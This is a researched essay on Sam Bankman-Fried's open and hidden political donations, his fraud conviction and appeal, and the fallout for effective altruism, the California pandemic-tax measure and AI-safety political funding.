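Later evidence supports him on both points. Not all of the Republican money was dark, since FTX gave $1 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC allied with the Republican Senate leader, Mitch McConnell. Young's *FTX gave $1 million to McConnell-backed super PAC* dates the gift to 27 October 2022, about two weeks before the bankruptcy. Bankman-Fried's claim that he gave equally to both parties holds only if he counts Salame's giving as his own. Salame's $24 million, the $1 million from FTX and the $15.5 million that the two men gave One Nation add up to $40.5 million, almost exactly Bankman-Fried's disclosed total. But most of that money was public, under Salame's name, and counting it would mean also adding other FTX executives' donations to Democrats to the Democratic total.

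### One Nation and the McConnell dinner

Schleifer was the first to report that Bankman-Fried had given $10 million to One Nation, a 501(c)(4) allied with McConnell, and that Bankman-Fried and Salame had attended a private dinner with the senator. The watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington credits Schleifer with both discoveries in *Mitch McConnell-tied dark money group bolstered by millions from FTX fraudsters*.

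Two later documents support his report of the gift. Prosecutors introduced evidence at trial that Bankman-Fried wired $10 million to One Nation in mid-August 2022, directly from an Alameda account, and that Salame gave another $5.5 million of Alameda's money. CREW then obtained One Nation's 2022 tax return, which lists contributions of exactly those amounts. The return doesn't identify the donors, but together with the wire records it leaves little doubt that One Nation received the money. Bankman-Fried's $10 million was the group's third-largest contribution that year, when its revenue was more than $124 million.

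Less evidence exists about the dinner, which took place within weeks of the $10 million transfer. Schleifer wrote that McConnell was in "the final sprint of fundraising for the 2022 midterms" and that Bankman-Fried wanted "a more sympathetic ear for his financial and personal pet projects". CREW suggests that the gifts were enough to secure the dinner. The timing is consistent with that, but neither the tax return nor the wire records could show what the two men discussed, or whether McConnell would have met such a rich donor anyway.

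The tax return also helps to explain why a donor would choose this route. In 2022 One Nation gave more than $60 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC that shares its office and staff. The super PAC had to name One Nation as the source, but nobody had to disclose who had given the money to One Nation. The nonprofit spent another $85.8 million on what it called grassroots issue advocacy. Much of this went on advertisements criticising the same Democratic senators the super PAC was attacking, and One Nation did not have to report it to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign-finance law.

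Prosecutors also introduced a spreadsheet of political gifts by Bankman-Fried and his colleagues, many of them labelled with the name of a member of Congress. CREW's *Did FTX channel a political contribution through a little-known dark money group* called the spreadsheet the first large-scale confirmation that he was a major dark-money donor. The recipients included Majority Forward, which is allied with the Senate Democrats, so he gave secretly to both sides.

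One entry records $100,000 on 19 August 2022 to a nonprofit called Liberty Champions, for a member named Lee. CREW couldn't find a nonprofit by that name, but it found a super PAC called Liberty Champions that supported Senator Mike Lee of Utah. The super PAC reported receiving $100,000 five days after the date of the entry, from a little-known group that shared its treasurer. CREW treats the match as a reason to investigate. It doesn't prove that the two payments were the same money, because $100,000 is a common donation size.

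### The straw-donor case

Prosecutors first charged Bankman-Fried in December 2022, with eight counts of fraud, money laundering and campaign-finance offences, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX* (Shroff and Reavis, 2024), a teaching case from the MIT Sloan School of Management. The eighth count concerned political donations. An updated and much more detailed indictment in February 2023 alleged that he and his co-conspirators had made more than 300 illegal contributions, worth tens of millions of dollars, either in the name of a straw donor or with corporate funds.

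The alleged scheme hid where the money came from and got around the legal limits on donations. FEC records showed no gifts from Alameda to candidates or PACs for the 2022 midterms, despite the $100 million in the company's own spreadsheet. In dozens of cases, according to the indictment, Bankman-Fried used a straw donor to send more money to a candidate he had already given to.

Schleifer analysed the indictment on the day it came out. In the summary Puck printed with his article, he argued that prosecutors had "correctly" ignored the coordination of contributions between Bankman-Fried and his allies, and had concentrated on "a more brazen fraud". People in politics often agree on which candidates to support, and may share an adviser, as long as each uses his own money. Salame and Nishad Singh would have been ordinary political allies if they had donated their own salaries on Bankman-Fried's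 advice, but the alleged crime was that the money wasn't theirs.

Singh pleaded guilty to campaign-finance charges on 28 February 2023. Schleifer described him and Salame as "simultaneously players and pawns" in Bankman-Fried's political operation. That April he identified Salame as the second co-conspirator, whom prosecutors had called only CC-2, and in May he asked whether Salame would turn against his former boss. Salame pleaded guilty in September but did not testify at Bankman-Fried's trial.

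By then, prosecutors had dropped the campaign-finance count against Bankman-Fried. They did so in July 2023 because the Bahamas, which had extradited him on other charges, had not agreed to extradite him on that one. The donations remained part of the case. The August indictment, covered in Blockworks' *New indictment alleges Sam Bankman-Fried gave more than $100M to politicians*, alleged that he had used stolen money for political donations, among other things.

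As a result, the jury never decided whether he had broken campaign-finance law. It convicted him in November 2023 on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, after a trial in which politics played a small part. Fortune (2023) attributed this to the prosecutors' focus on events in the Bahamas rather than in Washington. Their witnesses were mainly his former lieutenants and victims of the fraud. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024.

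A federal appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction on 12 June 2026. It found that he had used FTX as "his own personal piggy bank" and had spent customers' funds on property, investments and political contributions (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). He had argued that the trial judge should have let him show that his investments were sound and that people would eventually get their money back. The court answered that the fraud was complete once he moved customers' money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he might return it (ABC News, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*). On that reasoning, showing that he expected Alameda's profits to cover the donations would not have helped him.

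Kaplan had already rejected a motion for a new trial that Bankman-Fried wrote himself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026). Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon the same week he lost his appeal, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). On 10 September he asked the Supreme Court to review his conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order. He called the forfeiture a "crushing fine", according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. The petition was still pending in late October, and EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) gave 16 November as the deadline for the government's response.

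### "No reason to believe"

In his November 2022 conversation with Kelly, Schleifer raised the question of whether Bankman-Fried's political and philanthropic projects had also been mismanaged. "I have no reason to believe that as of now," he said, "but anything is possible at this point." Within a month, prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried with campaign-finance crimes.

In a narrow sense, the remark is more defensible than it might seem, because Schleifer was asking how the projects were run, whereas the criminal case was about where the money came from. A lobbying group funded with stolen money can still keep good accounts and hire capable people. But in the same interview Schleifer said that Bankman-Fried's team had "ended up screwing up" the California campaign, so he already knew of one badly managed project. He had also just described Salame's donations as Salame's own money. He mistakenly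 assumed that the people named in the filings were the real donors, as campaign-finance reporters usually must because they work from those filings.

Schleifer corrected course fairly quickly. By mid-February 2023 he had obtained internal FTX filings and was asking what Gabe Bankman-Fried had known about Salame's "dark money machine". In March he reported on subpoenas in the campaign-finance investigation.

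### The media grants

Bankman-Fried also gave money to the press. On 11 November 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, Schleifer listed the recipients on Twitter as ProPublica, Vox, The Intercept, Semafor, the Law and Justice Journalism Project and a podcast. He later put the total committed at $10 million or more. In *Did Sam Bankman-Fried's Millions Buy the Media's Loyalty?*, Soave (2022) reported that The Intercept had received only $500,000 of a promised $3.25 million, which left it with a budget shortfall, and that ProPublica's $5 million grant was still in progress.

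Soave suspected that Bankman-Fried had hoped to buy goodwill. He pointed to the many admiring magazine profiles and to what he considered gentle coverage even after the collapse. The New York Times described a business that had expanded too fast, and The Washington Post focused on the pandemic-prevention funding that was lost. But Soave acknowledged that neither newspaper had taken a grant, so the grants can't explain the articles he disliked most.

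They didn't protect Bankman-Fried at Vox either, where reporter Kelsey Piper published messages in which he agreed that his talk of ethics was largely a front. Schleifer thought the exchange had finally "punctured his mystique" among true believers.

Newcomer, who had Schleifer on his podcast that month, offered an explanation that fits the coverage better. He thought reporters had a blind spot for Bankman-Fried because of his effective altruism, elite background, professed scepticism about crypto and Democratic politics. They trusted him because he seemed to share their values. Newcomer considered this unconscious bias, not corruption. He added that reporters could not be expected to uncover every fraud, and that even FTX's investors had apparently noticed nothing.

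Schleifer partly agreed about the profiles. He joked that every reporter had dutifully mentioned the beanbag Bankman-Fried slept on, in case readers had missed it "in the first 40 pieces". This criticism applied less to his own work than to most, because he had asked about the business motives behind the giving and looked for the undisclosed money. But he too had treated the altruism as sincere. Even after reading Piper's interview, he asked himself whether the image and the donations had been an elaborate con and answered that he was "not ready to go that far".

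## What the collapse of FTX did to effective altruism's political plans

Schleifer thought FTX's collapse harmed effective altruism whether or not Bankman-Fried had been sincere. In *The Bankman-Fried Mystique*, his interview in Puck, he said it had created "an existential crisis" for the movement.

### Money and reputation

The obvious loss was money. Schleifer described the effective altruism of ten years earlier as a kind of debating society, whose members read about randomised trials and tried to steer donations towards cheap, life-saving measures such as malaria nets. By 2022 its members liked to say they had few funding constraints. Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz had made billions of dollars available, and millions were going to AI safety, cash transfers and Democratic politics.

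Schleifer put at least as much weight on the movement's reputation. Bankman-Fried had done more than anyone to bring effective altruism into the mainstream, constantly giving interviews about his moral code and earning to give. He had become the movement's public face, so its reputation was in trouble when he looked like a fraudster.

The natural reply is that one man's fraud does not show what effective altruists believe. The five people who ran the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's longtermist grantmaking body, took this position when they resigned. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues condemned any deception by FTX's leaders and wrote that being a good actor in the world means striving for honesty and integrity. In a comment on the letter, a former Alameda employee who had clashed with Bankman-Fried wrote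 that his flaws were not "at all a function of EA". The commenter said that he had always seemed more interested in power than in doing good, and that he reminded them of stories about certain people in politics, but added that readers should give this guess hardly any weight.

Others in the thread were less reassured. One thought Bankman-Fried had probably seen no conflict between his actions and his principles, which would make the principles dangerous. Someone who judges actions only by their consequences can excuse breaking a rule whenever the expected benefit looks large enough, and wishful thinking can make it look larger than it is. The commenter suggested that people go through a long checklist of ways they might be mistaken, with outsiders if possible, before breaking ordinary moral rules for a greater good.

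Kerry Vaughan, who had friends among Alameda's first employees, alleged that several of the movement's leaders had heard years earlier about poor financial controls at Alameda, though not about fraud. Former employees disagreed in the thread about how accurate this was. If Vaughan was right, the movement's leaders could be at fault for promoting Bankman-Fried even if its beliefs were sound.

Schleifer said it did not matter whether the association was fair, because "no one will ever look at effective altruism the same ever again". That is a serious concern for political work. A candidate who accepts help from an effective altruist has to consider how an opponent will describe it, since even a good philosophical defence does little to counter an attack advertisement.

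"Existential crisis" was too strong as a forecast about the movement's survival. *Misanthropic Altruism*, a hostile essay in Compact, says that scandals such as Bankman-Fried's downfall led many effective altruists to renounce the name, but that six grantmakers aligned with the movement gave out $1.25 billion in 2025. The name remains a political liability. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that leading voices in the Trump administration were attacking effective altruism. They complained that it promotes AI "doom", according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). They could have made that complaint even if FTX had never existed, so Bankman-Fried can't be blamed for all of the movement's later political troubles.

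### Three departures

The week FTX failed, Kelly introduced Schleifer's story *The S.B.F. Pandemic* to Puck's readers. Kelly wrote that Bankman-Fried's fall would undo "an entire thriving political and philanthropic operation" and end Democrats' hopes of a new George Soros, the financier who has long been one of the party's biggest donors. Several people around that operation soon lost their positions.

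Gabe Bankman-Fried resigned from Guarding Against Pandemics within about two weeks of FTX's collapse. He had held fairly junior jobs in Democratic politics before his brother's fortune made him the head of one of Washington's most talked-about advocacy groups. Schleifer reported that the group had spent about $1 million on lobbyists and $3 million on a townhouse, and paid its many consultants well. It had other donors, but it had lost its founder and his brother's money. Schleifer said that Gabe had risen through access to that money and fell when his surname became a liability.

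Barbara Fried stepped down as board chair of Mind the Gap, which she had helped found in 2018. Schleifer heard that she had emailed the board to defend her son and say she did not want to be a distraction while she helped him. Donors welcomed the decision. Many insiders had only recently learned that she was his mother.

Mind the Gap was in a better position than Gabe's group because it did not depend on one fortune. It was also a Democratic network with no formal place in effective altruism, though its founder shared some of the movement's ethics. In the acknowledgements of a recent book, she credited her sons with showing her the nobility of utilitarianism's central principle. She described that principle as a commitment to everyone's wellbeing, with each person counting as one.

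Schleifer told Kelly that the fear of contagion on the left was "a little overblown". But by 29 November he was reporting the exit of Sean McElwee, the well-connected head of the progressive polling group Data for Progress, after a no-confidence vote there. Puck's summary of the story described McElwee as the latest person "to get singed by the FTX scandal" and mentioned the power of "social media contagion". The damage had spread beyond Bankman-Fried's family.

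### The California pandemic measure

One of Bankman-Fried's projects, the California ballot measure on pandemic prevention, continued for a year and a half after FTX collapsed. It would have added a tax of 0.75 per cent on personal income above $5 million for ten years. Someone with an income of $6 million would have paid another $7,500 a year.

State analysts expected the tax to raise between $500 million and $1.5 billion a year, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proponents Withdraw Initiative to Provide Funding for Pandemic Detection and Prevention* (2024). A quarter would have gone to public health programmes and another quarter to school building improvements such as better ventilation. The remaining half would have funded a new California Institute for Pandemic Prevention, under an independent scientific board. Wilkinson and Cole explain in *Report on Initiatives Removed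 Propositions* (2024) that the institute would have made grants for metagenomic sequencing that could detect any pathogen. This technique reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for particular diseases, so it can find a virus that nobody was looking for, which would be especially useful if the virus were new or engineered.

The campaign relied on $12 million from Alameda and on money from Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's foundation. Schleifer put the foundation's share at $9.5 million in May 2022, and the Los Angeles Times' *What's the fate of California's pandemic preparedness ballot measure* later put it at $10 million. Even the lowest estimate of the revenue, $5 billion over the decade, comes to about $230 for every dollar the two donors spent, so a donor thinking in expected values could see the campaign as worth funding even with quite a small chance of winning. The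 highest estimate, $15 billion, was half of what the brothers had wanted from Congress.

That calculation leaves out what taxpayers would lose, which opponents focused on. Jon Coupal of the Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association asked why anyone was discussing higher taxes when the state had a surplus of nearly $50 billion, as KFF Health News' *Tech Titans Want the Richest Californians to Pay for Pandemic Preparedness* reported in spring 2022. The Bay Area Council, a business group, took no position on the measure but warned that higher taxes could drive away the rich residents whose payments had produced the surplus.

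The measure never reached the 2022 ballot. Schleifer blamed Bankman-Fried's team for "an act of self-sabotage", but in KFF Health News' *California’s Public Health Tax Is Dead for the Year*, the people involved say they had the roughly one million signatures they needed and deliberately missed the 30 June deadline. They submitted the signatures a day later, which moved the vote to November 2024. Inflation had made voters wary of new taxes, and Governor Gavin Newsom had never publicly supported the measure. Govern For California, a group that campaigns against tax increases, has since claimed credit for persuading the backers to wait.

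Wilkinson and Cole give a third version, in which the campaign did not have enough signatures by the deadline. This is the least likely of the three, because the campaign already had nearly all the signatures it needed in April and handed in well over a million valid ones the day after the deadline. A deliberate delay fits the dates better, although campaigners who had missed the deadline by mistake would also have had a motive to call it deliberate. Such a delay may even be what Schleifer meant by self-sabotage, since the backers had spent millions to get on that year's ballot and then gave up their place. The caution was reasonable at the time, and in November 2022 Californians rejected another tax on high incomes, which the ride-hailing company Lyft had backed to pay for electric-vehicle infrastructure.

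Waiting until 2024 hurt the campaign, because by then its main sponsor was a convicted criminal. In late November 2023, the Los Angeles Times found that the campaign had $78.56 left and had received no cash for 15 months, so donations had stopped by about August 2022, about three months before FTX failed. The newspaper linked the end of the brothers' contributions to the earlier slump in cryptocurrency prices. FTX's collapse made that money much harder to replace. Matt Lesenyie, a political scientist who has studied ballot measures, said that an opponent would ask, "Why does Sam Bankman-Fried get to write the law?" Open Philanthropy no longer supported the measure, and the medical and public health organisations that had endorsed it gave the campaign no money.

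On 25 June 2024, Newsom announced an agreement on pandemic prevention. The state would move an existing medical research programme into its health agency and widen its remit to cover technologies relevant to pandemics, according to the Governor of California's *California to focus on pandemic preparedness and prevention through precision medicine research* (2024). Two days later the proponents withdrew their measure. California lets proponents withdraw a measure until the state certifies it for the ballot, so campaigners who have gathered enough signatures can use their measure to bargain with the government.

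The campaign had been open to such a bargain since July 2022, when it offered to drop the tax in return for money for health departments, safer school buildings and the new institute. Wilkinson and Cole judged that the 2024 compromise had much of the same policy effect as the measure, but this is hard to accept because the measure would have raised at least $500 million a year, while the compromise reorganised and expanded an existing state programme. The backers got something for withdrawing, but with no money for a campaign they were in a poor position to demand more.

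### The FTX Future Fund and AI safety

AI safety lost funding from the Future Fund, a philanthropic body separate from Bankman-Fried's election spending. *Announcing the Future Fund* set out a plan to distribute at least $100 million in 2022, and possibly up to $1 billion. The safe development of AI came first in the fund's list of interests, followed by catastrophic biological risks. The fund was particularly keen on projects that could eventually spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In a June progress report, the fund's team said its main aim for the year was to test new ways of giving money away, including an open call for applications and regranting, in which a funder lets other people choose some of the grants.

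Schleifer reported that the FTX Future Fund claimed to have committed more than $160 million, well above its minimum, though this was money promised and not necessarily paid. The fund's team resigned in an open letter on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Schleifer posted the letter on Twitter, as Reynolds (2022) noted in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. Beckstead and colleagues wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund, and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants.

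The five signatories included Will MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, and Avital Balwit, who had managed Flynn's campaign that spring. Balwit's move from electoral politics to grantmaking shows how closely the two were connected within the movement, even though the money came through separate organisations.

Schleifer wrote very little about AI in his FTX coverage outside Puck's paywall. *The Bankman-Fried Mystique* mentions AI safety once, in a list of causes. This is partly because Bankman-Fried's main political projects concerned pandemics. AI researchers lost grants in the collapse, but this coverage contains no evidence of an AI lobbying campaign on the scale of the pandemic one.

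### The remaining money

Schleifer told Kelly that Bankman-Fried's political and philanthropic projects were dying in their current form, and that "now the death just needs to be managed". He wondered whether Moskovitz would rescue them and said he had reported on talks about a rescue. Moskovitz's foundation did not save the California measure.

Moskovitz was already at least as large a political donor as Bankman-Fried. Schleifer (2024) estimated in *DustinBucks* that Moskovitz spent up to $100 million against Donald Trump in the 2020 election. Bankman-Fried spent about as much over three years. Both figures include estimates of undisclosed gifts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the movement still had its most important political donor. It mainly lost the much larger sum that Bankman-Fried might have spent later.

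Moskovitz approached politics very differently from Bankman-Fried. Schleifer called him sceptical of influence-peddling, almost to the point of hostility. When Moskovitz committed $20 million to groups backing Hillary Clinton in 2016, he wrote that he had reservations about anyone using large sums to influence elections. He first met Biden in February 2024, at a San Francisco hotel, years after helping him win the presidency. The meeting was ostensibly about AI safety, though Schleifer thought the obvious subtext was another round of donations. Soon afterwards Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave the Biden campaign at least one cheque for $929,000. The couple could replace Bankman-Fried's money in a presidential race, but they did not replace him as a donor determined to elect champions of pandemic prevention.

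By 2026 AI companies and their investors were financing rival super PACs in House primaries. In *I’m launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*, White traced one network, Leading the Future, to OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and another, Public First, to Anthropic. Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI safety law. *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* described donating to him as one of the most cost-effective opportunities its author had ever encountered, much as Snyder-Beattie had argued for Flynn. A mailer from a Leading the Future affiliate told voters that "Bankman-Fried's buddies are bankrolling Bores for Congress", according to a CoinDesk report reposted by MEXC. In *The Industry That Shared SBF’s Donor Circles Is Now Using His Name*, Grigera Naón (2026) noted that several people in the AI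 industry's own political effort had moved in donor circles that overlapped with Bankman-Fried's. Groups favouring AI safety spent $19 million on Bores, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. He lost to Micah Lasher by 39 per cent to 35 with 85 per cent of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Bores came much closer than Flynn had, but he was already an elected politician, and Lasher promised to pursue the same AI regulation.
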